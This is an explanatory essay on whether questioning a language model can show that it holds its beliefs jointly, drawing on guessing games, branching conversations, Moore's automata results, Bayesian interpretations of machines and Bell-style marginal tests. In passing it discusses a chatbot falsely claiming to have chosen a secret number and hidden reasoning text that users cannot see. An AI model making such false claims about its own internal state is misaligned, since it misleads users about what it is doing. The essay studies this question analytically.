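# Whether questioning an AI system can show that it holds its beliefs jointly

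## What it means for a system to hold beliefs jointly

A system holds beliefs jointly when one internal state determines its answers to many questions together. A system without such a state can still answer questions, but it works out each answer separately, using the question and the conversation so far. The distinction also applies to people and simple computer programs. It has become pressing for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people mostly learn what these models "think" by asking them, and a list of answers does not by itself show how the system arrived at them.

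A guessing game shows the difference. A user asks a chatbot to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret, and the chatbot replies that it has one. In response to the user's questions, it says that the number is odd, is greater than 5, and is not 9. Only 7 remains, and the chatbot names 7 when the user asks for the number. A player who had 7 in mind all along would give these answers, but a player who had no number in mind and only avoided contradicting its earlier answers could give them too.

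### A definite choice or a spread of probabilities

A fair human player picks a number $x$ before the first question and consults it every time, so each answer is a function of $x$. If $x = 7$, the answers to "is it odd?" and "is it prime?" are fixed, as are the answers to every question the user never asks. A commitment is a particular choice that is already in place before anyone asks about it. It is the simplest kind of joint-belief representation, the general term for one internal state that fixes many answers together.

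A system can also hold beliefs jointly in a looser sense, without having chosen a number. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of answers to a set of questions. In the guessing game, it needs only ten probabilities, one per number, because the number determines the answer to every question. Suppose each number has probability 1/10. Five of the ten are odd, so the probability of a yes to "is it odd?" is 1/2. This is a marginal probability, the probability of an answer to one question considered alone. A yes to "is it greater than 5?" also has a marginal probability of 1/2. But only 7 and 9 are both odd and greater than 5, so the probability of two yeses is 1/5, rather than the 1/4 it would be if the answers were independent. Given a yes to "is it greater than 5?", the probability that the number is odd falls from 1/2 to 2/5. This is a conditional probability, and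 it follows from the same ten probabilities.

A program could instead store only those ten probabilities. When the user asks whether the number is odd, the program picks yes or no at random with equal probability. If it picks yes, it sets the probabilities of the even numbers to zero and raises those of the odd numbers to 1/5 each. The program never contradicts itself, and it can name a number once the questions have ruled out all the others, but it has no chosen number before then. Its transcripts also occur with the same frequencies as those of a fair player who draws a number at random beforehand. For example, the program answers yes to "odd" and then yes to "greater than 5" with probability 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5, which is also the chance that the fair player drew 7 or 9. So a system can base all its answers on a joint distribution without having made a definite choice.

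A system that answers question by question treats "Is it 7?" as a new problem and works out which reply would fit at that point. It holds neither a number nor ten probabilities. Its earlier replies remain in the conversation, and a capable system can check against them, so it may go a long way without contradicting itself. But nothing connects the replies it would give to questions that nobody has asked yet.

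Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, put that bond into arithmetic. They told a model to think of a number and then asked "is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on, each in a separate run. If the replies are honest and the number does not depend on the question, the probabilities of a yes have to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“is it } i\text{?”}) = 1.$$

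The sum is 1 for both a committed player and the program with ten probabilities, so we can't use it to tell them apart. For most of the 17 models that Huang and colleagues tested, the sum was well below 1.

People disagree about whether to call any of this belief. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical blog post by Jessica, a speaker retreats from "beliefs" to "subjective distributions" to "belief-like representation" as the audience objects to each term. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that engineers already speak of a system's "models" and "probabilities", words that imply less. The term "joint-belief representation" also implies little, since the small program with ten probabilities has one and we need not suppose that it has a mind.

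### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who reads a consistent set of answers and concludes that the system "had a number in mind" has taken several steps at once. At least three claims are in play:

- (a) Some joint model fits the answers.
- (b) The system's internal state encodes such a model.
- (c) The encoded model produces the answers.

If (c) is true, the other two are true as well. Otherwise they come apart.

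A joint model can fit a system's answers even if nothing inside the system encodes it. The physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of the parlour game Twenty Questions shows how. The players agree on no object in advance, and each may give any answer that leaves some object consistent with all the answers so far. The object emerges from the questions. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom exercise built on Twenty Questions, compares a language model's play to this version. Suppose the players use numbers from 1 to 10, and their answers are "odd", "greater than 5" and "not 9". Only 7 fits all three, but when the first player spoke, nobody had 7 in mind or had assigned probabilities to the ten numbers. The record of answers and the rule against contradictions do amount to a list of surviving candidates, but whoever answers next may still give any answer that leaves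 at least one.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot's play in similar terms. It suggests that, at any point in the game, one can think of all the objects consistent with the answers so far as existing "in superposition", with each new answer shrinking the set. The paper explicitly takes no stance on whether the model represents any such set, although people often quote the passage as an account of what is inside the model. As the paper describes it, the superposition belongs under (a).

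In the reverse case, the system encodes a model but does not use it. For example, the chatbot could write "7" in a private notepad that is never fed back to it. The system's memory would then contain a definite number, but its answers would not be based on that number.

Examples from real networks are less clear-cut. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play games with hidden facts, such as an opponent's card in a form of poker. They trained probes, small models that read some property off a network's internal numbers, to recover the hidden fact. In four of five comparisons, the probe did better than the model's own guess when asked directly. They also made an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal numbers to see which outputs change. Pushing the network towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on its moves.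 They estimate that playing the best move for the decoded beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games, so much of the information seems to have gone unused. The result suggests (b) without (c), but it is not a clear instance, because the intervention did have some effect and a probe that finds one hidden card has not found a joint distribution over many questions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found something similar on a smaller scale. They had a small open model do sums and end with a yes-or-no verdict, and tracked how strongly its probabilities favoured one verdict. On average, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens (roughly, words) before the verdict, and a probe could detect it in the model's internal state. Interventions shifted the preference locally but did not reliably change the verdict.

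These studies do more than an ordinary questioner can. Chalmers separates behavioural interpretability, which explains a system from its inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which explains it from its internal mechanisms. A behavioural test similarly uses only inputs and outputs, and it is directly relevant to (a). Claims (b) and (c) are about mechanism, and it is not obvious that any amount of questioning can test them.

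### What a language model carries from one turn to the next

The guessing game is stranger with a language model than with a person because of how the model works. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long series of layers, where later tokens pick up information from earlier ones. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

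Sampling means picking a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one.

The model's input at each turn is the conversation so far, including its own replies. Training also stores a great deal of information in the weights, the fixed numbers that define the network. Chalmers places standing beliefs there, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. But the weights are the same in every game, so a number picked for this game has to be in the text or in the activations, which are computed from the text.

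*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores for the next token, and chance enters only when the software picks that token. Suppose a thousand users send the same request to choose a secret number, and the model answers each of them "DONE". The model is then in the same state in all thousand conversations. If it later tells one user "3" and another "8", the difference arose after that point, so neither answer reveals a number already chosen for that user's game.

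All the games could still share one choice. The shared state might encode 7 every time, or it might encode 7 after one wording of the request and 4 after another. Experiments can test this, and in Shkolnikov's trials the later answers spread over all ten options.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turn the same point into a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. They conclude that an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation cannot both leave its secret open in the transcript and answer consistently with one fixed secret. Their proof takes two secrets that both fit the transcript and a question whose correct answer differs between them. The agent's reply has the same probabilities whichever secret is the real one, but the rules require different replies. The theorem seems too strong as worded, because an agent that picks 7 in every game can reply using only the public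 conversation, keep its number out of the transcript and always answer consistently. The proof does rule out a secret that varies between games with identical transcripts, which is what most people mean by "pick a number".

The rule that identical conversations give identical states needs two qualifications, the first of which is minor. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces the variation in outputs at temperature 0 mainly to server load. The number of requests that a machine handles together can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. This noise can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, but it is unlikely to hold hidden information.

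Many current models write hidden reasoning text before they reply, and in a guessing game that text can contain a choice such as "I'll take 7". If the software keeps the text in the input for later turns, the model has a real commitment that the user cannot see, and two games that look identical to their users may differ in their hidden text. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a hidden monologue would let a chatbot hold on to an object. Whether the software keeps the text depends on the product. In the standard multi-step example in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the system carries the visible messages from step to step and discards the reasoning, though developers can also pass reasoning items back in. So "the same conversation" has to mean the same complete input, including the hidden parts.

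### Asking the same state different questions

Branching means restarting a system several times from the same conversation and asking a different question each time. An interrogator can do this with a language model by sending the earlier text again with a different question at the end. This is impossible with a person, because someone who is asked "is it 7?" and then "is it 3?" has already heard the first question before answering the second.

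Shanahan and colleagues observe that a button for regenerating the last reply is enough to test whether a chatbot has settled on an object in a guessing game. If the user regenerates the reply in which the chatbot reveals its object, sometimes a different object appears that is just as consistent with the earlier answers. Baldelli and colleagues turned this into a protocol. They ran a game of Hangman for four turns and then split it into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the transcript. A player with a fixed word should confirm that word and reject the rest.

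Branching is still a behavioural test, since it uses only inputs and outputs, but it collects far more than a conversation does. A system's response profile in a given state is the complete list of answers it would give to every admissible question. A conversation follows a single path, and each answer changes the state that produces the next one. Branching asks separate questions from the same state, so it samples that state's profile directly.

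Suppose we take ten branches of the number game from the moment after the chatbot says it has a number, and ask about a different number in each. A player that has committed to a number will always say yes in exactly one branch. The program with ten equal probabilities draws afresh in each branch. It also averages one yes per set of ten, but about 35% of the sets contain no yes and about 26% contain two or more. Contradictions between branches are therefore evidence against a definite choice, but not against a joint distribution. This evidence appears only when branches are compared, because the program never contradicts itself within a single conversation.

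The way a program picks its replies can make this interpretation unreliable. If it always gives the more likely reply, as a model does at temperature 0, it answers no to all ten questions. Together those answers rule out every possible number, even though each no is more likely than yes when considered alone.

### Sincerity and having a point of view

Suppose the chatbot says early on that its number is not 7 and at the end that it was 7 all along. If a person with a number in mind said both, one of the statements would be a lie or a mistake. If the chatbot never had a number, neither statement misreports one, and its false claim was the initial one that it had thought of a number. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence that the choice already existed, and warns that this can make a model look deceptive when it had nothing to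 conceal. The same problem arises when more is at stake. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives reasons for its recommendations. We can't know whether those reasons are sincere without knowing whether they helped produce the recommendations.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model has no true voice behind the characters it plays, so literal talk of its beliefs makes little sense. Herrmann and Levinstein dispute the more general sceptical argument that a system which only predicts text cannot have beliefs. They reply that a training goal does not determine how the system meets it, and that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text.

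Whether a model holds its beliefs jointly partly determines whether it has a view beyond its individual answers. If a single state lies behind its answers about prisons, policing and drug laws, it makes sense to ask what the model's view of criminal justice is, and to object when an answer misstates it. If the model works out each answer separately, there is no underlying view to misstate, and rewording a question may change the answer. This may vary by subject. A number that a model is asked to pick and keep secret is about the least favourable case for joint belief, since neither training nor the visible conversation settles it. A model that fails to hold on to such a number might still answer every question about the geography of France from one stable store.

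## What questions and answers can determine in principle

In the 1950s, mathematicians studied what an observer can learn about a sealed machine by questioning it. The machine has a number of internal states. The observer puts in a question, and the machine gives an answer that depends on its state and may then move to a different state. The observer sees the questions and answers but never the states. Some of the results Edward F. Moore proved in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) are limits on what such an observer can work out.

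### When asking changes the machine

Moore proved that for some machines, no run of questions reveals the state in which the machine started. This is true even if the observer has the machine's full blueprint, which lists the answer and the next state for every combination of state and question. It is also true even if, for any two states, some run of questions would tell them apart.

His own example had four states, but a machine with three is enough. It is red, green or blue, and it accepts two questions, "Is it red?" and "Is it green?". It answers truthfully and then turns red. The question about red separates red from the other two colours, and the question about green separates green from blue, so for any two colours, at least one question tells them apart. But only the first answer gives information about the machine's original colour, because the machine is always red afterwards.

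| Starting colour | One run: "red?" then "green?" | One run: "green?" then "red?" | Two copies: "red?" to one, "green?" to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | yes, no | no, yes | yes / no |
| green | no, no | yes, yes | no / yes |
| blue | no, no | no, yes | no / no |

If the observer first asks "red?", the machine gives the same answer whether it started green or blue. If the observer first asks "green?", it gives the same answer whether it started red or blue. Further questions don't help, because after the first question the machine is red in every case. A yes to the first question reveals the starting colour, but no single sequence of questions identifies it in all three cases.

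*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) notes that later writers took this as a toy model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. It also summarises the finding as showing that a machine's initial state cannot be determined. That is too broad, because if the coloured machine kept its colour after answering, two questions would always be enough to determine its initial state.

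The observer can do better at identifying the machine's final state. Suppose again that for every pair of states, some series of questions tells the two apart. The observer picks two states the machine might be in now and asks the questions that separate them. The answers rule out at least one possibility, and the observer repeats this until only one current state is left. So an observer can learn a machine's current state without knowing its starting state. Similarly, a chatbot's final "7" in a guessing game may reveal only its state at that moment.

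An observer with copies of the system can determine its starting state, as the last column of the table shows. Moore called an experiment on several copies a multiple experiment, and branching a conversation with a language model is an experiment of this kind. If the blueprint has $n$ states and every pair is distinguishable, $n-1$ copies always suffice, because the observer can use each copy to rule out at least one remaining candidate. A language model's answers are partly random, so one copy per question gives only a sample, and the observer needs many copies to estimate how probable each answer is.

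### What a finite record leaves open

Moore proved that if an observer cannot open a machine and does not know how it works inside, no finite experiment can establish even how the machine would behave in every case. This holds however many copies of the machine the observer can test.

The proof can be reconstructed as follows. Suppose the longest branch of the experiment contains 1,000 questions. A second machine could contain a copy of the first and a counter. It would give the copy's answers to the first 1,000 questions and the opposite answers after that. The two machines would give identical answers in every branch of the experiment but differ from question 1,001 onward. Adding more branches of up to 1,000 questions would not distinguish them, and for longer branches the same construction works with a larger counter.

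The rival needs extra states for its counter, though. If the observer knows that the machine has at most $n$ states, that limit rules out rivals with long enough counters. Two machines with at most $n$ states each either agree on every series of questions or disagree on some series of at most $2n-1$ questions. An observer who tries every series of that length, each on a fresh copy, therefore learns how the machine would answer a series of any length.

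Asking every possible series of questions is practical for a small machine. With three states and two possible questions, there are $2^5 = 32$ series of five questions each. But a machine with only twenty bits of memory can have about a million states, so the guarantee requires asking every possible series of about two million questions. Language models are far larger. A model with a limit on input length has finitely many possible inputs, so a bound exists, but it is too large for anyone to use.

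### The smallest machine behind the answers

Suppose the observer learns everything about a machine's behaviour, meaning its answer to every question after every possible history. How much does this determine about the machine's internal workings?

John Myhill and Anil Nerode gave the central idea in the late 1950s. Call two histories equivalent if the machine would give the same answers after both of them, whatever anyone asked next. In symbols, histories $u$ and $v$ are equivalent when, for every further series of questions $w$,

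$$\text{answers to } w \text{ after } u \;=\; \text{answers to } w \text{ after } v.$$

In the number game, a player who answers according to the remaining numbers will answer later questions the same way whether the history is "odd, then greater than 5" or "greater than 5, then odd". The player doesn't need a record of the order to do this.

We can build a machine from this by making one state for each group of equivalent histories. Equivalent histories stay equivalent after the same further question, so the moves between states are well defined. No machine with the same behaviour can have fewer states, because a machine that is in the same state after two histories gives the same answers from then on, so histories that are not equivalent need different states. Another machine with equally few states must also have one state per group and make the same moves between them, so the smallest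 machine is unique except for the names of its states.

Calude and colleagues prove a version of this for machines with no fixed starting state. They show that merging all states that give the same answers to every series of questions produces the smallest machine with that behaviour, again unique up to relabelling. Their construction uses only the machine's responses. Researchers have since used Myhill–Nerode equivalence to measure whether a language model has recovered a model of the world.

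Behaviour reveals only the smallest machine that would behave the same way. The actual machine may be quite different, in a way that matters for joint belief.

There are two ways to build a device that has an "add one" button and answers the questions "Is the count odd?" and "Is the count a multiple of 3?". The number machine stores a single number from 0 to 5, adds one at each press, and returns to 0 after 5. It works out both answers from that number. Instead of a single number, the two-counter machine has two counters that don't affect each other. It uses one, which alternates between 0 and 1, to answer whether the count is odd, and the other, which cycles through 0, 1 and 2, to answer whether the count is a multiple of 3.

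If both machines start from zero, they always give the same answers. The smallest equivalent machine has six states, and so does each of these. One has the numbers 0 to 5, and the other has the $2 \times 3$ combinations of counter positions. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies to them, and by its standard they are the same machine with different labels for its states. For example, the state labelled 4 in one machine is labelled "first counter at 0, second counter at 1" in the other.

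Yet one machine derives both answers from a single stored number, while the other keeps a separate counter for each answer. This is very close to the distinction between a joint-belief representation and question-by-question answering, but under the theorem it is a choice of labels. The two counters taken together are also a single state that fixes both answers, but the same is true of the complete internal state of any deterministic machine, so this can't be what makes a representation joint in an interesting sense. The machines differ in how they respond to internal changes. Changing one counter changes the answers to only one question, whereas changing the stored number from 3 to 4 changes both answers.

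Machines can also have surplus states. If the number machine counts from 0 to 11 instead of 0 to 5, it has separate states for 2 and 8, but no answer ever depends on the difference, and the Myhill–Nerode construction merges the two. Calude and colleagues give a more complicated case, in which two ten-state machines always give the same answers, although no mapping of either machine's states onto the other's preserves the transitions between them. The extreme example of familiar behaviour produced by an unfamiliar internal structure is the philosopher Ned Block's giant lookup table, which stores a reply for every possible conversation.

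The gap is wider for random systems. For these, we can count two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all future answers. For the fair player, who draws a number before the game, two histories are equivalent exactly when they leave the same numbers in play. The machine built from histories therefore has one state for each set of remaining numbers, up to 1,023 states if the user may ask about any set. That machine is the program that holds only ten probabilities. The construction starts with a player that has a definite number and produces a program without one, because it describes what an observer of the transcript would know about the player.

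### From some answers to all the others

If we assume a limit on the number of states, we can use a finite experiment to draw conclusions about questions nobody asked. Other assumptions may need far fewer questions. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues work out a general version in *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction* (2026). They fix a set of admissible questions and define a system's state as its complete response profile over that set, so two conditions that agree on every question count as one state. "Ontic" is a philosopher's word for how a thing is, as opposed to what someone knows about it.

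Their key quantity, query ambiguity, measures how different two states can be when they agree on the questions that somebody has asked. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the family of states that the system might be in, $d_P(f,g)$ for the largest gap between the answers of states $f$ and $g$ on a chosen set of questions $P$, and $d_{\mathcal{U}}(f,g)$ for the largest gap on any admissible question. The ambiguity at tolerance $r$ is

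$$\omega_P(r) = \sup \{\, d_{\mathcal{U}}(f,g) : f, g \in \mathcal{F},\ d_P(f,g) \le r \,\}.$$

In the number game, a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, and the family contains the ten profiles of players committed to the numbers 1 to 10. If the observer has asked only "is it odd?" and "is it greater than 5?", the profiles for 7 and 9 agree on both questions but give opposite answers to "is it 7?". The ambiguity at zero tolerance is therefore 1, its maximum. Four well-chosen yes-or-no questions reduce it to 0, because they allow 16 combinations of answers, enough to give each of the ten numbers a different one. The observer can then work out the answer to every other question.

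If the family also includes a system that works out each answer separately, any pattern of yes and no is possible, and the ambiguity stays at 1 until the observer has asked every admissible question. Four answers determine the rest only if the observer assumes that a single number fits all the answers. That assumption does not come from the mathematics, and it is most of what the observer wants to establish.

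The main theorem links this ambiguity to prediction. Imagine an observer who compresses a system's answers to some questions into a summary, and uses the summary to predict its answers to a separate set of target questions $P$. Let $L$ be the smallest worst-case error that any predictor can achieve from that summary. Let $R$ be the smallest worst-case error in reconstructing the complete profile from the same summary. Then, for a family whose members differ by a limited amount,

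$$L \;\le\; R \;\le\; \omega_P(2L).$$

The left inequality holds because anyone who can reconstruct the whole profile can read the target answers off it. For the right inequality, suppose two states lead to the same summary. The predictor must make the same prediction for both, and that prediction is within $L$ of each state's true answers, so those answers differ by at most $2L$. The query ambiguity then limits how far apart the two complete profiles can be.

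A summary that predicts the target answers well also contains nearly everything about the profile, provided that the targets leave little ambiguity about it. This condition is needed because, if all the targets concern whether the number is odd, a summary that records only that will predict them perfectly but contain almost nothing else about the number.

Zhang and colleagues need further assumptions for families with infinitely many states. One is compactness, which implies that for any chosen distance, some finite set of representative profiles comes within that distance of every member of the family. If a growing list of target questions eventually separates every pair of states in such a family, the prediction error shrinks to zero exactly when the recovery error does.

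To say how many questions this takes, they assume that the family is effectively low-dimensional. The number of representatives needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ must grow no faster than $C\varepsilon^{-d}$, where $d$ plays the part of a dimension. The questions outside the original input must also reveal at least a fixed share $\alpha$ of the difference between any two states. For a suitable choice of at most $m$ targets,

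$$R \;\le\; \frac{2}{\alpha}L + \frac{2+\alpha}{\alpha}\left(\frac{C^2}{2m}\right)^{1/(2d)}.$$

The second term arises because the number of questions is limited, and it shrinks slowly as that number grows. Halving it takes $2^{2d}$ times as many questions, which is 64 times as many when $d = 3$ and about a million times as many when $d = 10$. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for some families, this rate is the best possible up to constant factors when the same set of targets must be used for every way of making the summary. Nobody knows what $d$ would be for a language model's answers about politics or geography, or whether such a number exists.

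Researchers tested the idea on simulated systems whose complete profiles they knew, and on recordings from rats' brains. The recordings had no known true profile, so they used the internal coordinates of a larger trained model as a substitute. Training a smaller model to predict neural activity made those coordinates slightly easier to recover, raising the share of variance explained by about 0.024. This is weak support for using the method on systems whose states are not independently known.

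The framework also assumes that a state has one fixed response to each question, regardless of earlier questions. The coloured machine violates this assumption within a single run, but not when each question goes to a separate copy, so for a language model the theory applies to branching into separate copies. The framework can handle random answers if the response is defined as an average, such as the probability of a yes. But even perfect recovery yields only a profile. The number machine and the two-counter machine have the same profile at every stage, so in this framework they are in the same state.

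### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Perhaps the only difficulty is that the observer cannot see inside the machine. If we could see every internal state and every transition between states, we might expect to be able to tell what the machine believes, or at least whether it believes anything.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a precise test for whether such a reading is permissible. It starts with a machine that receives inputs and changes state. An interpretation adds two things: a model $\phi(s \mid h)$, the probability of input $s$ if hypothesis $h$ is true, and a map $\psi(h \mid y)$ that assigns each internal state $y$ a set of probabilities for the hypotheses. The interpretation is consistent if the assigned beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Whenever input $s$ can take the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$,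 the new beliefs must satisfy

$$\psi(h \mid y') = \frac{\psi(h \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid h)}{\sum_{k} \psi(k \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid k)}.$$

The new state's belief in each hypothesis must equal the old belief multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the input, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. If the interpretation gave the input zero probability, the condition places no constraint on the new belief. This version covers hypotheses whose truth does not change over time, and a more general one allows the hidden facts to change.

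One of their examples is a device that stores a single whole number $k$. It starts at 0, adds 1 for one kind of input and subtracts 1 for the other. Call the inputs heads and tails. We can interpret the device as trying to work out which of two coins is producing them, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands heads 25% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin, so the belief in that coin is

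$$\frac{1}{1+3^{-k}}.$$

This probability is 1/2 at the start, 3/4 after one head and 9/10 after two. A tail reverses the effect of one head, just as the device subtracts 1, and every change follows Bayes' rule.

The same holds if the two coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time. Each head then multiplies the odds by 9, and the belief after one head is 9/10 instead of 3/4. The device's states and moves are therefore consistent with different beliefs. Any pair of mirror-image biases works, so there are infinitely many consistent interpretations. There is also a trivial one, in which the model has only one hypothesis and the device is always certain of it.

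The interpretations can also differ in kind. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that keeps separate counts of heads and tails. One can interpret it as estimating the bias of a single coin, anywhere from 0 to 1, or subtract the tails from the heads and interpret it as judging whether the coin is the 75% or the 25% one. Suppose it starts with no preference among biases, or between the two coins, and then sees 20 heads and 10 tails. On the single-coin interpretation, it expects a head next with probability 21/32, or about 66%. On the two-coin interpretation, it is more than 99.99% sure of the heads-heavy coin and expects a head with probability of almost exactly 75%. Even complete knowledge of how the machine works would not favor one interpretation over the other. Virgo and colleagues allow that other facts might, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

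The condition excludes many interpretations. If a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other on every input, the only consistent interpretations give it the same beliefs in every state. So some facts about the machine constrain what we may say it believes.

A system's actions further limit which beliefs it can be assigned. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require the machine to take the best available action given its assigned beliefs and an assigned goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decision-making when some facts are hidden.) The beliefs still need only be consistent, and may be wrong about the actual world. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume that a theorist knows how a system would behave under any series of inputs, over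 any number of trials. They find that even then many combinations of beliefs and goals generally fit, and that every system has at least one that fits, though it may be trivial. A pattern of behaviour can be the single best one for some combination of beliefs and goals exactly when it involves no randomness, but other combinations still fit the same behaviour.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret anything that keeps its surroundings within acceptable limits as having beliefs about them. This includes a doorstop, but the interpretation is trivial because a doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. The paper contrasts the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with every clue, and suggests that we take a system's model of its surroundings more seriously the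 more it depends on the system's state. It offers no measure of this, and it treats the choice of interpretation as partly the observer's in every case.

Unlike a coin counter, a chatbot can answer questions about what it believes, and its answers could help us choose between interpretations. Suppose we give the counting device a screen that shows its confidence in the heads-heavy coin, and it reads 50% before the first toss and 75% after a single head. If we take the display as a sincere report about the coin, this rules out the interpretation in which the two coins land heads 90% and 10% of the time. But the device's moves between states don't establish that the display is sincere. If we assume it is, we also have to check that the reports agree with one another, because probabilities that look sensible individually may not fit any joint distribution.

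## Testing whether one set of probabilities fits all the answers

Suppose a chatbot says it has secretly written yes or no on each of three cards, A, B and C. A questioner branches the conversation many times and asks about two of the cards in each branch. For every pair of cards, the two answers differ in 90% of branches, and for each card, half of the answers are yes. Two cards could easily differ that often, but no three cards could produce all of these results.

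With only two possible answers, at least two of the three cards must match, so at most two of the three pairs can differ. This holds for each of the eight ways to fill in the cards, and therefore for any mixture of them:

$$P(A \ne B) + P(B \ne C) + P(A \ne C) \;\le\; 2.$$

The chatbot's three rates add up to 2.7, so no joint distribution over the three cards fits its answers.

The general question, called the marginal problem, is whether the probabilities of answers to questions asked singly or in small groups are all marginals of one joint distribution. For three yes-or-no questions A, B and C asked in pairs, a joint distribution exists exactly when the answers to each question are equally frequent whichever other question it is paired with, and four inequalities hold. The inequalities concern the disagreement rates, which are how often the two answers in each pair differ. The first is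 that the three rates add up to at most 2, because at most two of the three pairs can differ at once. The other three are that no rate exceeds the sum of the other two, because if the answers to A and C differ, the answer to B must differ from one of them.

### From Boole to Bell

The logician George Boole studied constraints of this kind in the mid-nineteenth century and called them "conditions of possible experience". They became famous through physics. In 1964 John Bell derived an inequality that must hold if the results of measurements on a pair of particles exist before anyone measures them. In 1969 Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt turned it into a practical test, known as CHSH.

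In the CHSH test, one experimenter asks either question $a_1$ or question $a_2$ of the first particle, and another asks either $b_1$ or $b_2$ of the second. In a standard example, the answers to $a_1$ and $b_1$ always agree, those to $a_1$ and $b_2$ agree 3/4 of the time, and so do those to $a_2$ and $b_1$. If all four answers exist in advance, those to $a_2$ and $b_2$ can differ only when at least one neighboring pair in the chain $a_2$, $b_1$, $a_1$, $b_2$ differs. That happens at most 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1/2 of the time. Quantum theory allows the answers to $a_2$ and $b_2$ to differ 3/4 of the time, and experimenters have observed violations of such limits.

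Physicists usually summarise the result in a single number, $S$. The correlation of two questions is the rate at which their answers agree minus the rate at which they differ, and $S$ is the sum of three correlations minus the fourth. If the answers are predetermined, $S$ lies between −2 and 2. In the example, $S$ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5.

The philosopher Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that, for this arrangement, a joint distribution over all four answers exists exactly when the inequalities of this type hold, and exactly when some model with predetermined answers fits the data. Bell's question about particles is therefore a case of the marginal problem. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024) describes the same failure, calling a set of observations "contextual" if no global distribution reproduces every local one.

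Physicists can keep the two particles far apart, so that measuring one cannot affect the result from the other. But when someone asks an AI system two questions in the same conversation, the first can affect the answer to the second.

### What a failure rules out

The results for the three cards rule out one fixed distribution sampled regardless of which questions the questioner asks, but they don't rule out a joint state that changes under questioning. Suppose the chatbot always has the same word on all three cards, chosen at first by a fair coin toss, and after each question it switches the word on all three with probability 0.9. At every moment a single internal state fixes its answers to all the questions, but any two successive answers differ 90% of the time, as in the example.

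A second chatbot, with no cards, can do the same. It tosses a coin for its first answer, then reverses its previous answer with probability 0.9 each time. Its transcripts occur with exactly the same frequencies as those of the chatbot with cards, however long the questioning goes on. A violated inequality shows that the answers depend on the questioning, but not whether there was a joint state for the questioning to disturb.

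### Why a pass proves less

Passing the test leaves even more possibilities open. For example, two systems might each answer yes or no to questions A, B and C. The first tosses a fair coin for each answer, so each of the eight combinations has probability 1/8. The second picks at random among the four combinations with an even number of yeses (zero or two), each with probability 1/4.

Both systems say yes to each question half the time, and for any two questions they give yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no a quarter of the time each. A questioner therefore can't tell them apart using data on single questions and pairs, however much is collected. But in the second system any two answers determine the third, and it never says yes to all three questions, which the first does one time in eight. The questioner has to ask all three in the same run to see the difference. Similarly, if a system answers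 twenty questions at random but always gives an even number of yeses, its answers to any nineteen of them look like coin tosses.

Checking pairs separately can also miss inconsistencies. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives exact conditions for two propositions to fit together, but warns that meeting them for every pair does not establish that one joint distribution fits the whole system of beliefs. In the three-card example, each pair is possible but the three together are not.

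Any list of probabilities for logically unrelated questions asked one at a time fits a joint distribution, since we can multiply them as though the answers were independent. A system that works out each answer separately will therefore pass the test. Such a system can fail only if the questioner asks several questions in one run or chooses questions whose contents overlap, such as "will it rain?" and "will it rain or snow?".

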